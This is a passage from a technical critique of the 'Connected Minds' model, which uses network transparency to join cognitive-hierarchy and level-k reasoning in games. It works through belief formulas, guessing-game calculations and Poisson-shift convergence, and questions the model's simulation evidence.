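
$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{f(0) + f(1) + \dots + f(k-1)}.$$

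A level-$k$ player believes that everyone else reasons at a level below $k$, and is right about the proportions of players at those lower levels.

They used a Poisson distribution for $f$, in which the share of people at level $h$ is $e^{-\tau}\tau^h/h!$ and $\tau$ is the average depth of reasoning. Each further step of reasoning takes more working memory, so it's plausible that fewer and fewer of the people who reach one level go on to the next. If the ratio of the share at level $h$ to the share at level $h-1$ is proportional to $1/h$, the distribution is Poisson. Estimating the share at each level separately improved the fit by less than 1 per cent in four of the five data sets where they tried it. Across 24 sets of guessing-game data, their estimates of $\tau$ had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, though individual estimates ran from 0 to nearly 5. They suggest that a $\tau$ of 1.5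 should predict behaviour reasonably well in new games.

In a population with a mean reasoning depth of 1.5, about 22 per cent of members are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2, 13 per cent at level 3 and 7 per cent at higher levels.

### The belief of a player in a network

In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player somehow knows the true proportions of the shallower players. Ebrahimi and colleagues ask what happens if the player gets them from a network instead. In the Connected Minds model, a level-$k$ player's belief about the share at each level $h$ below $k$ is

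$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)\,p^{k-h}}{f(0)\,p^{k} + f(1)\,p^{k-1} + \dots + f(k-1)\,p}.$$

Here $k$ is the player's own strategic depth and $h$ is the level whose share the player is estimating. The transparency $p$ is above 0 and at most 1, and the weight $p^{k-h}$ multiplies a level's visibility by $p$ for each step it lies below the player's own. The sum in the denominator makes the believed shares add up to 1.

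When $p = 0.5$, a level-3 player gives a weight of 1/2 to level 2, which is one step down, 1/4 to level 1 and 1/8 to level 0. Multiplying these weights by the true shares gives 0.126, 0.084 and 0.028, which add up to 0.237. Dividing each product by that total gives the player's belief: 53 per cent at level 2, 35 per cent at level 1 and 12 per cent at level 0.

| Level | True share | Level-3 player's belief, $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.1$ |
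|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 3 and above | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $p = 1$ every weight is 1 and the formula becomes the cognitive hierarchy belief. As $p$ nears 0, the player's belief concentrates on the level just below their own, which gives the level-k belief. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the two theories may describe the same way of thinking in people who see larger or smaller parts of the population.

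Even at $p = 1$ the player is wrong about the population as a whole, because the belief omits the 19 per cent at level 3 or above. The omission matters less for deeper players, since a level-5 player leaves out only about 2 per cent.

To find the guesses, start at the bottom and work up. The level-3 player at $p = 0.5$ works out that level-0 players guess 50 on average, that level-1 players guess 33.3 and that level-2 players guess 25. The expected average is 0.12 × 50 + 0.35 × 33.3 + 0.53 × 25, or about 30.9, and two thirds of that is 20.6. (The calculation ignores the small effect of the player's own guess on the average. Counting it in a group of eight would lower the level-1 guess from 33.3 to 31.8.)

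| Level | Share of population | Guess at $p=1$ | Guess at $p=0.5$ | Guess as $p$ nears 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 22.8 | 18.2 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 22.5 | 17.0 | 6.6 |
| Average guess | | 33.5 | 32.3 | 30.3 |

Transparency doesn't affect level 0 players, who have no beliefs, or level 1 players, who believe everyone is at level 0 whatever $p$ is. These players make up 56 per cent of this population, so the average guess changes by only about three points between the extremes of $p$, though deeper players' guesses change much more. At $p = 1$, guesses level off a little above 22 at deeper levels, because each new level adds few people to those a player takes into account. In an opaque network, guesses keep falling by about a third per level.

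The $k$ in the weight matters less than it seems because the factor $p^k$ appears in every term of the numerator and denominator. It cancels, leaving weights proportional to $p^{-h}f(h)$. The friendship paradox would produce the same weights if each extra level of depth multiplied a person's number of ties by $1/p$. At $p = 0.5$, a level-2 player would have twice as many ties as a level-1 player and four times as many as a level-0 player. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the distortion to homophily, but a network without homophily in which ties increased with depth at this rate would give the same beliefs about shallower players.

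*A generalized cognitive hierarchy model of games* (Chong, Ho and Camerer, 2016) had already joined the two theories with one parameter. In that model, players raise each lower level's true frequency to a power $\alpha$, which the paper interprets as a stereotype bias. A value of 1 gives the cognitive hierarchy, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, players think that everyone below them is at the most common lower level. Opacity instead makes players overestimate the share of the lower levels closest to their own. In the population used here, an extreme stereotyper at level 3 would expect only level-1 players and guess 22.2, while a level-3 player in an almost completely opaque network would expect only level-2 players.

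### The shape of the belief, and the opposite bias

Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that if the true distribution of depth is log-concave, so is every player's belief, however distorted, at any level and any $p$. A distribution is log-concave if the ratio of each level's share to the previous level's never rises as the level goes up. The shares can rise to a peak and then fall, but they can't rise again after falling.

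The proof only needs those ratios. In the population with a mean depth of 1.5, the ratio of level 1 to level 0 is 1.5, and the next ones are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.375. The weight multiplies every ratio by $1/p$. At $p = 0.5$ they become 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75, so they still fall from each level to the next. The peak moves from level 1 to levels 2 and 3, which a player deep enough to see both would think equally common. Leaving out the top levels doesn't change the ratios among the rest.

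A player with such a belief sees nothing strange in it, since an accurate observer of a population that reasons more deeply might hold the same belief. But this result depends heavily on the formula. Someone with many level-0 relatives and many level-2 colleagues, but few level-1 contacts, would see a distribution of levels with two peaks. A smooth weight like $p^{k-h}$ rules out such neighbourhoods.

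Samples could also be biased towards shallow reasoners, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call naive bias. The same formula covers this case if $p$ can exceed 1, so that visibility rises with each step down in level. With $p = 2$, the level-3 player thinks that 49 per cent of players are at level 0, 37 per cent at level 1 and 14 per cent at level 2. Players at levels 2 to 5 then guess 28.6, 27.3, 26.9 and 26.9, all higher than with an undistorted view. Something like this could happen if the people with the most ties tended to be shallow reasoners.

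Ebrahimi and colleagues focus on the bias towards deep reasoners because they consider it more realistic. They cite research on the false consensus effect, but this is weaker support than it looks. That effect is the tendency to overestimate how many people are like oneself, whereas players in the Connected Minds model overestimate how many people reason slightly less deeply than they do and think that nobody reasons at their own level.

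### Three accounts of the weight

The weight $p^{k-h}$ is a simple summary of a network, and Ebrahimi and colleagues give three accounts of how it could arise.

In the homophily account, people form ties with others who reason about as deeply as they do, and each level of difference multiplies the probability of a tie by $p$. A level-3 player is therefore $p^2$ times as likely to have a tie with a given level-1 player as with another level-3 player. This account is the closest to the rest of the literature on biased samples. It requires people to sort by depth of reasoning, which Ebrahimi and colleagues assume without measuring. It also requires depth to be fairly stable, because people can hardly choose friends by something that changes with the situation. The evidence on stability is mixed. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of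 All?*, cite work by Georganas, Healy and Weber, who found that players' levels were mostly consistent within a family of similar games but not across families. People may still sort by education or occupation, and so indirectly by how they tend to approach games.

In the ranked-feed account, an online platform lists other people in order of similarity, starting with those one level below the user, then those two levels below, and so on. The user goes on from each rank to the next with probability $p$ and so reaches rank $r$ with probability $p^r$. This produces the formula only if everyone at a given level shares a single rank, but in an ordinary feed each person or post has its own. If a thousand level-2 users came first, a level-3 user would have to scroll past all of them to reach anyone at level 1, and the weight on level 1 would be far smaller than $p^2$. A platform that sorted by similarity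 would also put people at the user's own level at the top, but this account omits them.

The third account describes a search for information that starts from a level-$k$ player and passes down the hierarchy. At each level it continues to the next with probability $p$ and stops otherwise, so it reaches level $h$ with probability $p^{k-h}$. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare this to a random walk with restart, the method behind Google's PageRank. But a random walk on a real network would follow ties to people at any level, while this search only moves down one level at a time. It isn't obvious why someone looking for information would ask people who reason less and less deeply. The probability of reaching a level also doesn't depend on how many members it has, so the search doesn't explain where the population share $f(h)$ comes from.

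Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the homophily account on simulated networks. They gave 2,000 agents depths drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3 and created ties with a probability that fell exponentially with the difference in depth. For each agent, they then found the value of $p$ that best matched its neighbours. The estimate was about 0.9 when ties were random and declined steadily as homophily increased. The formula fitted the neighbourhoods well at every level of homophily, which they take as evidence that one number can represent a complex network.

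It is much weaker evidence than that. A probability that falls exponentially with distance is the weight $p^{k-h}$ written another way, so a good fit among the shallower neighbours was guaranteed, apart from chance. The estimate of 0.9 where one would expect 1 is probably also due to chance, since $p$ can't exceed 1 and random variation can only lower the average estimate. A more informative test would use networks in which ties depend on something else, such as where people live or work.

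### Leaving out equal and deeper reasoners

If ties form as the homophily account describes, people have ties to both deeper and shallower reasoners and are most likely to form ties with people at their own level. The belief formula, however, covers only levels below the player's own. In the population with a mean depth of 1.5, at $p = 0.5$, about 32 per cent of a level-3 player's contacts are also at level 3 and 7 per cent are deeper, so the player ignores 39 per cent of the neighbourhood sample. A level-1 player ignores 82 per cent and concludes from the other 18 per cent that everyone guesses at random. The representativeness assumption therefore holds in this model only for the part of the sample below the player's level.

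Ebrahimi and colleagues justify this by assuming that players either can't distinguish equal and deeper reasoners from noise or mistake them for variants of shallower ones. The formula follows if the player dismisses these contacts as noise, because they then drop out of the sample. If the player mistakes them for shallower reasoners, they stay in the sample and raise the count at some lower level. For example, if the level-3 player took all of the 39 per cent who reason at least as deeply for level-2 players, the player would believe that 71 per cent were at level 2 instead of 53.

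In the guessing game, a level-0 player might pick any number, so no single guess can prove to a level-3 player that others reason more deeply than the player believes. But if nearly a third of the player's contacts all guess 20.6, the number the player would have picked, chance is a poor explanation. People in Frick and colleagues' model could always find a consistent explanation for what their contacts did, but a player here would have trouble finding one. The problem doesn't arise because the model has only one round, in which players choose before seeing anyone's guess.

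The omission comes from the cognitive hierarchy model, and Camerer and colleagues gave three reasons for it. People have limited working memory and don't always understand their own limits, so they may not realise that others think further. People are also overconfident about their relative skill in many areas. And a player who counts others at the same level needs a guess that is the best response to a group in which some people make the same guess, which is harder to work out. When Camerer and colleagues included same-level players, the model fitted five data sets worse.

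Koriyama and Ozkes (2020) came to the opposite conclusion in *Inclusive Cognitive Hierarchy*. They distinguish strong overconfidence, in which players think everyone else reasons less deeply than they do, from weak overconfidence, in which players think nobody reasons more deeply but some may reason equally deeply. Data from their jury-voting experiment favoured the weak version. In a questionnaire afterwards, 96 per cent of subjects said they had at least sometimes thought others might be reasoning as they did. Subjects had no financial incentive to answer carefully, but the result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that nobody ever thinks this.

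Players' guesses change a great deal when they can believe that others reason as deeply as they do. The figures below use the same population and, at $p = 0.5$, give a player's own level a weight of 1, as in the homophily account.

| Level | Shallower only, $p=1$ | Own level too, $p=1$ | Shallower only, $p=0.5$ | Own level too, $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 19.3 | 25.0 | 12.1 |
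| 3 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 20.6 | 10.3 |

If players count their own level, transparency matters even to those at level 1. As $p$ nears 0, players come to think that everybody is at their own level, so their best guess must be two thirds of itself, and only 0 satisfies this. Every player above level 0 would then choose the Nash equilibrium, including those who reason only one step. Opaque networks therefore lead to level-k reasoning only if players leave out others at their own level.

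In other games the omission can matter even more. Koriyama and Ozkes describe a game in which each player chooses a number and all want the total to be zero. With five players, someone who expects the other four to choose 1 each should choose −4, and someone who expects −4 from each should choose 16. Level-k players therefore get further from the equilibrium of 0 with each step of reasoning, and Koriyama and Ozkes prove that players in the cognitive hierarchy also end up arbitrarily far from it in games like this. Players who count their own level stay within a fixed distance of it. This doesn't happen in the guessing game, because a player's best guess moves by only two thirds of any change in the expected average.

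Halevy and colleagues directly tested whether people think the way these models require, using two games. In the first, the opponent has an action that is best for them whatever happens, and anyone confident that the opponent will take it can count on \$12. In the second, the opponent has no such action, but a player who imagines shallower opponents and works up from there will expect one of two particular actions from them and a payoff above \$12, and so should value this game more. This prediction holds for any belief about the mix of shallower levels, so it applies to the Connected Minds model at every value of $p$.

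The subjects were 235 students in Toronto, who chose their actions and then said which guaranteed amounts they would accept instead of playing. Among those who made the strategic choice in the first game, 55 per cent of the valuations contradicted the prediction. The share fell to about half with additional controls, such as one for a preference for smaller games. It was 64 per cent among players who were confident that their opponent was rational, for whom the prediction is sharpest.

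These players may not have believed that their opponent reasoned more deeply than they did. They may have been unable to predict a rational opponent and preferred the game in which they didn't have to. If that belief were the main cause, we would expect more subjects to contradict the prediction when the opponent was an economics doctoral student than when it was an undergraduate. But 16 per cent of subjects fitted the prediction only against the doctoral student, and 12.5 per cent only against the undergraduate. The others behaved the same way against both.

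People react when they know that their opponents are likely to reason more deeply. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, had undergraduates play the guessing game in groups of eight. Those who played against each other guessed 35.1 on average, while those who knew that the other seven were economics graduate students with training in such games guessed 28.6. One in ten of the second group guessed below 1, which nobody did in the first. Other undergraduates made eight guesses, against groups in which graduate students gradually replaced computers choosing at random, and their average guess fell as the number of graduate students rose. Just over half of these subjects seemed to guess haphazardly throughout, so the change came from the rest.

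Agranov and colleagues think that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models can account for this with an extra assumption, such as that undergraduates take graduate students to be one level above them. A level-2 undergraduate who would normally guess 22 then expects the graduate students to guess about 14 and so guesses about 9.5, which takes more steps of reasoning than level 2 allows. In the Connected Minds model, a player's depth is fixed, and the network changes only what the player believes about people who reason less deeply. If people reason further when they know deeper reasoners, their contacts would affect their depth $k$ as well as their beliefs.

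## What transparency means and how it sets the size of the error

In the Connected Minds model, a network changes players' beliefs only through its transparency, $p$. People use the word "transparency" for at least three things: how far someone's view reaches, whether they know the shape of the network, and whether they have statistics for the whole population. The model covers only reach. The other two would also change what people believe, but in different ways.

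### Reach, knowledge of the network and population statistics

Reach determines who is in a player's sample. In the population with a mean depth of 1.5, a level-3 player's sample at $p = 0.5$ is 12 per cent level 0, 35 per cent level 1 and 53 per cent level 2.

Someone who knows the shape of the network can correct that sample. If the level-3 player knows that each step down the hierarchy halves a person's visibility, they can divide the three shares by 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 and rescale the results to get the true 28, 41 and 31 per cent. So a player with a short reach and full sampling awareness has the same belief as a player at $p = 1$.

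Partial knowledge gives a result in between. Suppose visibility falls by a factor $p$ with each step, but the player thinks it falls by a factor $q$. After the correction, the weight on level $h$ is $(p/q)^{k-h}$, so the player has the same beliefs as an uncorrected player whose transparency is $p/q$. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$, this ratio is about 0.71. If the player overcorrects, say with $q = 0.4$, the ratio is 1.25 and the player gives too much weight to shallow reasoners. The model leaves out $q$, which is the same as setting $q = 1$ for everyone. An estimate of $p$ from people's choices therefore combines how far people see with how aware they are of that limit.

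Breza, Chandrasekhar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2018), in *Seeing the forest for the trees?*, compared villagers' beliefs about the ties between households with a nearly complete map of those ties in 75 villages in Karnataka, India. They asked each of 4,554 villagers about five pairs of people, for example whether one of the two lent the other money. In 46 per cent of cases the villager didn't know. When villagers guessed, they were right 37 per cent of the time. Only about a third of the pairs had a tie, so villagers would have done better by always answering "no".

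Villagers also knew less about more distant pairs. Each extra step between a villager and the pair raised the chance of a "don't know" by 12 percentage points. Correcting a sample takes general facts, such as how sociable one's friends are or how much groups keep to themselves, and someone could know these without knowing who has ties to whom. But the villagers' general impression was also wrong. By Breza and colleagues' rough calculation, their answers implied at least 38 per cent more ties than there were.

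People can also know some things about a network and not others. *Network Beliefs and Behavior with Peer Effects* (2023) models games on networks in which a player may know only how many ties they have, or more. For example, someone learning a language can expect to have many conversations in it without knowing who they will be with. What players know matters even if they reason correctly from it. Breza and colleagues show that in a standard game of strategic complements, uncertainty about ties outside a player's own neighbourhood changes what everyone does.

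Ebrahimi and colleagues treat population statistics as another way of raising $p$. They list dashboards, published skill distributions and more varied recommendations among the tools a platform could use. They also propose an experiment in which subjects play the guessing game while seeing a histogram of everyone's previous guesses, which they assume would raise $p$ to 1.

That assumption is doubtful, because even at $p = 1$ players leave out everyone at their own level and above. A level-1 player has the same belief at every value of $p$, but the player's error would disappear if a reliable source reported that the mean depth was 1.5. Statistics might therefore be most useful to players who gain nothing from a longer reach. And a histogram of guesses doesn't show depths. If the average guess was 33.5, a player who expects the same average again can work out that 22.3 is the best reply without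 thinking about how anyone else reasons.

The experiment in *The friendship paradox* gave its local and full-information groups the same knowledge of the network but different information about the population. All the subjects had a map of their 20-person network and knew how everyone's payoff worked. The full-information group saw everyone in the network, so it corresponds to people with population statistics rather than to players at $p = 1$. In a companion experiment with nine-person networks, one treatment withheld both the map and the other players' payoff functions, so it can't isolate the effect of the map.

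### Why lower transparency makes opponents look deeper

Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that reducing $p$ always shifts a player's belief towards deeper opponents. Take a level-$k$ player and two values of transparency, $p_1$ and a lower one, $p_2$. For each level $h$ below the player's own, divide the share the player would believe in at $p_2$ by the share they would believe in at $p_1$. The true share $f(h)$ is in both and cancels, which leaves

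$$\frac{g_k(h \text{ at } p_2)}{g_k(h \text{ at } p_1)} = C\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{h}.$$

The constant $C$ is the same for every level and $p_1/p_2$ is greater than 1, so the ratio rises with each step up the hierarchy. For the level-3 player, lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the believed share of level 0 by 0.43, of level 1 by 0.85 and of level 2 by 1.71, with each factor twice the one before.

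The believed shares add up to 1 at both values of $p$, so they can't all rise or all fall. Because the ratio increases with $h$, the shallowest levels must lose share and the deepest must gain it. Wherever we divide the shallow levels from the deep ones, either every level on the deep side has gained share or every level on the shallow side has lost it, so the deep side's total rises. The perceived mean depth must therefore rise as well. In the example, the believed share of opponents at level 1 or above rises from 72 to 88 per cent, and the share at level 2 rises from 31 to 53 per cent.

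Since $f(h)$ cancels, the result holds for any true distribution of depth, but it depends on the form of the weight. In Chong and colleagues' model, where players exaggerate the most common lower level, a stronger bias multiplies each believed share by a power of $f(h)$. The ratio then rises up to the most common level and falls after it.

### How fast the perceived mean moves

The size of the shift follows a simple rule. The factor $p^k$ cancels from the belief formula, so the perceived mean $m$ is

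$$m = \frac{\sum h\,p^{-h} f(h)}{\sum p^{-h} f(h)},$$

where both sums run over the levels below the player's own. The derivative of $p^{-h}$ with respect to $p$ is $-h/p$ times $p^{-h}$. Differentiating therefore puts an extra factor $h$ into each term of both sums and multiplies the whole by $-1/p$. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{dm}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p}\left(\text{mean of } h^2 - m^2\right) = -\frac{\text{variance of the belief}}{p}.$$

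At $p = 1$, the level-3 player's belief has a variance of 0.585. By the rule, cutting $p$ to 0.9 should raise the perceived mean by about 0.059, and the exact figure is 0.061. At $p = 0.5$ the variance is lower, 0.478, but dividing by $p$ gives a rate of 0.955, so a small cut of the same size has a larger effect because it is a larger proportion of the remaining $p$. Each halving of $p$ has less effect than the last. The perceived mean rises by 0.38 from $p = 1$ to 0.5, by 0.27 from 0.5 to 0.25, and by 0.16 from 0.25 to 0.125.

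Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret the rule to mean that players who are less certain of others' levels change their beliefs more easily. Level-1 players are the extreme case of certainty, since they are sure that everyone is at one level and their belief has no variance. At $p = 1$, a level-5 player's belief has a variance of 1.24 and moves about twice as fast as a level-3 player's.

The table gives the mean depth that players perceive when the true mean is 1.5.

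| Player's level | Share of population | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.25$ | $p$ near 0 | Value of $p$ at which the player perceives 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 25% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 13% | 1.03 | 1.41 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 5% | 1.30 | 1.96 | 2.46 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1% | 1.43 | 2.38 | 3.18 | 4 | 0.94 |

### Overestimation compared with what

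Ebrahimi and colleagues describe low transparency as making players overestimate how deeply others reason, but their benchmark is the mean depth of the levels below the player's own. For a level-3 player, that mean is 1.03, so a perceived depth of 1.41 counts as an overestimate. The player faces the whole population, however, whose mean depth is 1.5. Compared with that, 1.41 is slightly too low and the supposedly undistorted 1.03 is much too low.

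The overconfidence that Camerer and colleagues built into the cognitive hierarchy lowers the perceived mean, while the locality bias raises it. For a level-3 player in this population, the two errors cancel when $p$ is about 0.41. Higher-level players leave out fewer people, so a smaller locality bias cancels their overconfidence. At $p = 0.5$, players from level 4 up overestimate the mean.

Most people in this population can't overestimate its mean depth, however opaque the network is. A level-$k$ player's perceived mean is at most $k-1$, so it is at most 1 for players at levels 1 and 2. Levels 0 to 2 make up 81 per cent of the population, and level-0 players have no beliefs about depth. Averaged over everyone at level 1 or above, the perceived mean is 0.47 at $p = 1$, 0.65 at $p = 0.5$ and at most 0.93 as $p$ nears 0.

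The same is true of any Poisson population. If every level-$k$ player perceived the highest mean they could, $k-1$, the average perceived mean among players at level 1 and above would be $\tau/(1-e^{-\tau}) - 1$, which is always less than the true mean $\tau$. Opacity makes a minority of deep reasoners overestimate the population's mean level, but the average estimate among players who reason at all is still too low.

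When the two errors cancel, the believed mean is right but the believed shares of the levels are still wrong. Correcting the level-3 player's belief at $p = 0.5$ would require moving 30 per cent of the population to a different level. At $p = 1$ it would require moving only 19 per cent, the share the player leaves out. Full transparency gives a player who ignores equal and deeper reasoners the most accurate shares possible, but not always the most accurate mean.

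Which kind of accuracy matters depends on what the player needs to predict. In the guessing game, the level-3 player needs to predict the average guess. At $p = 1$ the player expects 35.9 and the actual average is 33.5. At $p = 0.5$ everyone's guesses change, and the player expects 30.9 while the actual average is 32.3. The shorter reach at $p = 0.5$ gives the player less accurate shares but a more accurate prediction.

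### One number for a whole network

These calculations assume that a single $p$ can describe a player's view of a real network. Ebrahimi and colleagues' evidence for this is a simulation that built homophily into the networks using the model's own weight, so a good fit was to be expected.

Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the formula and the agents' actual neighbourhoods stayed below 0.2 nats. This divergence measures how badly one distribution stands in for another, and it is 0 if they are identical. In a population with the simulation's mean depth of 3, a level-3 player's belief at $p = 1$ diverges from the same player's belief at $p = 0.5$ by only 0.10 nats, and a level-4 player's by 0.19, so a bound of 0.2 is too loose to show that the formula describes such players' neighbourhoods closely. Part of the divergence must come from chance, since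 each agent has a limited number of neighbours, but the bound doesn't separate this from a poor fit.

All the simulated networks had either random ties or ties that depended on depth. None had hubs, which cause the largest distortions in the work on the friendship paradox and the majority illusion. In a different network, the fitting method can miss the distortion completely. For example, if the earlier population with a mean depth of 1.5 has no homophily, but people at level 1 have three times as many ties as everyone else, then 68 per cent of the shallower people a level-3 player sees are at level 1, when the true figure is 41. But the extra level-1 contacts reduce the shares of levels 0 and 2 in equal proportion, so the mean depth of the sample is 1.02, almost the same as the undistorted 1.03.

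Minimising the divergence means choosing the $p$ that reproduces the sample's mean, or comes closest if no permitted $p$ does. Here it would give $p = 1$, with a divergence of 0.14 nats. By the simulation's standards, this network would count as fully transparent and the formula as a good fit, even though the player overestimates the share of level-1 reasoners by 27 percentage points.

People in the same network can also have quite different views of it. In one of the networks in *The friendship paradox*, eight of the 20 positions have a single tie. A subject's best choice there is half the average choice of the others, and people with more ties have reason to choose higher numbers. If everyone chose correctly, the eight people with a single tie would all choose 5.13. If everyone took their neighbours to be representative, the one among them whose neighbour has four ties would choose 11.05,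 and one of the two whose neighbour has two ties would choose 4.48. The first overestimates others' choices and the second underestimates them, so no single $p$ describes both. Ebrahimi and colleagues leave it to future work to relate $p$ to measurable features of networks, such as how strongly they divide into clusters.

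## Why deeper reasoning does not correct the error

Deeper reasoners in the Connected Minds model leave fewer people out, but they end up with an accurate picture of the population only when transparency $p = 1$. At any lower transparency, their beliefs settle on a population different from the real one or, in some cases, don't settle at all.

### The population that deep reasoners perceive

A level-$k$ player's belief about each lower level $h$ is proportional to $p^{-h}f(h)$, because the factor $p^k$ cancels. If depth follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\tau$, then $f(h)$ is proportional to $\tau^h/h!$, and

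$$p^{-h}\,\frac{\tau^h}{h!} = \frac{(\tau/p)^h}{h!}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is the share at level $h$ in a Poisson distribution with mean $\tau/p$. The player still gives no weight to their own level or above, so the belief is that distribution without its top levels, rescaled to add up to 1:

$$g_k(h) = \frac{\text{Poisson}(h;\,\tau/p)}{F(k-1)}.$$

Here $F(k-1)$ is the share of the Poisson distribution with mean $\tau/p$ below level $k$. It approaches 1 as $k$ grows, so the belief approaches the whole distribution. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this result Poisson-shift convergence.

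With $\tau = 1.5$ and $p = 0.5$, the deepest reasoners perceive a mean depth of 3, twice the true figure. They think 5 per cent of people are at level 0, when 22 per cent are, and 58 per cent are at level 3 or above, when 19 per cent are. Players can come close to this belief without reasoning very deeply. A level-5 player perceives a mean of 2.4, a level-7 player 2.8 and a level-10 player 2.99.

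The next table shows how far each player's belief is from the truth, measured as the percentage of the population one would have to move to another level to correct it.

| Player's level | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 78 |
| 2 | 44 | 44 |
| 3 | 19 | 30 |
| 4 | 7 | 32 |
| 5 | 2 | 33 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 37 |
| Limit for ever deeper players | 0 | 39 |

At $p = 0.5$ the error shrinks up to level 3, because players leave out fewer people. After that it grows, because each further step adds a level whose share players overestimate. Ebrahimi and colleagues illustrate this with a trader who can process any amount of data but knows only other expert traders. The trader plays a strategy suited to a market of experts, but the market may be full of amateurs.

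Few people reason that deeply, however. In this population, fewer than one in a thousand are at level 7 or above. The theorem matters mainly because it counters the idea that enough reasoning about other people would eventually lead to the truth.

### Beliefs that never settle

Beliefs converge in the Poisson case because the share of level $h$ is $\tau/h$ times the share of the level below, and this ratio falls towards zero as $h$ grows. Opacity multiplies every ratio by $1/p$, but the ratio still falls below 1 at a high enough level, and the believed shares then start to fall.

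A geometric distribution has no such safeguard. Suppose the same fraction $c$ of the people who reach each level goes on to the next. The true share at level $h$ is then $(1-c)c^h$, and the believed share is proportional to $(c/p)^h$. If $p$ is greater than $c$, deep reasoners' beliefs still converge to a geometric distribution, with $c/p$ in place of $c$. If $p$ is smaller than $c$, then $c/p$ is above 1, so players think each level is more common than the one below it, up to their own.

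With $c = 0.6$, the mean depth is again 1.5, and 40 per cent of people are at level 0. Players' beliefs at increasing depths depend on $p$ as follows.

- At $p = 0.8$ the perceived mean settles at 3, and at $p = 0.65$ it settles at 12.
- At $p = 0.6$ players think that all the levels below their own are equally common, so the perceived mean is about half their own level.
- At $p = 0.5$ a level-5 player perceives a mean of 2.4, a level-10 player 5.9 and a level-20 player 14.5. Still deeper players perceive a mean about six levels below their own, whatever their level.

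The size of the error at great depth depends on how quickly deep reasoners become rare, which is hard to measure because there are so few of them. Camerer and colleagues preferred the Poisson distribution on the grounds that each further step of reasoning is harder than the last. If they are right, beliefs settle at every $p$.

### What the error costs in the guessing game

In the Poisson population, the winning number in the guessing game is 22.3 at $p = 1$ and 21.6 at $p = 0.5$. The table shows how far each level's guess is from the winning number. A minus sign means the guess is too low.

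| Player's level | Miss at $p = 1$ | Miss at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −3.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −4.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | −5.5 |
| Limit for ever deeper players | 0.0 | −5.7 |

At $p = 1$ each further step of reasoning brings the guess closer, and level 7 is almost exact. At $p = 0.5$ level 3 does best, and a level-7 player does worse than a level-2 player. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations that rewarded players for being close to the winning number. Level 2 did best in very opaque networks, and the most successful level rose as transparency increased.

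The level-7 player works out the guess correctly, but for the wrong population. The player guesses 16.1, and the winning number would be 15.9 in a population with a mean depth of 3 and full transparency.

### Depth without doubt

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that "network position trumps cognitive depth". The obvious objection is that they built this conclusion into the model. In the belief formula, a player's depth only determines which levels the player leaves out. It does not change the odds the player perceives between any two of the remaining levels. At $p = 0.5$, every player from level 2 upwards thinks that level-1 players outnumber level-0 players by 3 to 1, when the true ratio is 1.5 to 1.

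Ebrahimi and colleagues present this property as an advantage, because players' views of the people below them stay consistent as they reason further. But this consistency also prevents players from finding the error by comparing their views. If a level-4 player and a level-7 player discuss how common levels 0 to 3 are relative to each other, they will agree exactly, and each will probably feel more confident. If the rich and poor people in Frick and colleagues' model compared their views, they would at least notice that their neighbourhoods differ.

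In this model, strategic depth and sampling awareness are separate abilities. A level-7 player with no sampling awareness can follow a chain of seven guesses without wondering why they know so few people who guess at random.

People who reason more deeply may also be more likely to correct for the bias, in which case the model would exaggerate their error. The experiment in *The friendship paradox* tested a related question by giving subjects a cognitive reflection test, four questions whose intuitive answers are wrong. Subjects' choices in the experiment could range from 0 to 30. Among those who had seen only their neighbours' choices, each extra correct answer on the test was associated with choices about 0.26 closer to the best response for someone who corrects for the bias. But among those who saw everyone's choices, and so had no bias to correct, each extra correct answer was associated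 with choices about 0.8 closer to the best response. High scorers seem to be more accurate in general, and the test doesn't measure how many steps people reason about others. The result is at most a weak sign that more reflective people allow for a biased sample.

### Correcting the sample

A player who knows $p$ can recover the true proportions of the levels below their own by dividing each observed share by $p^{k-h}$ and rescaling. For a level-7 player, those levels include almost everybody, so the corrected picture is nearly complete.

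If the level-7 player is the only one who corrects, and knows it, their guess is 21.6, which is the winning number. If the player wrongly assumes that everyone else corrects, the guess is 22.3, because the player expects the others to guess as they would at $p = 1$. The remaining error of 0.8 is small, but to avoid it, players who correct their own sample must also judge how many others do.

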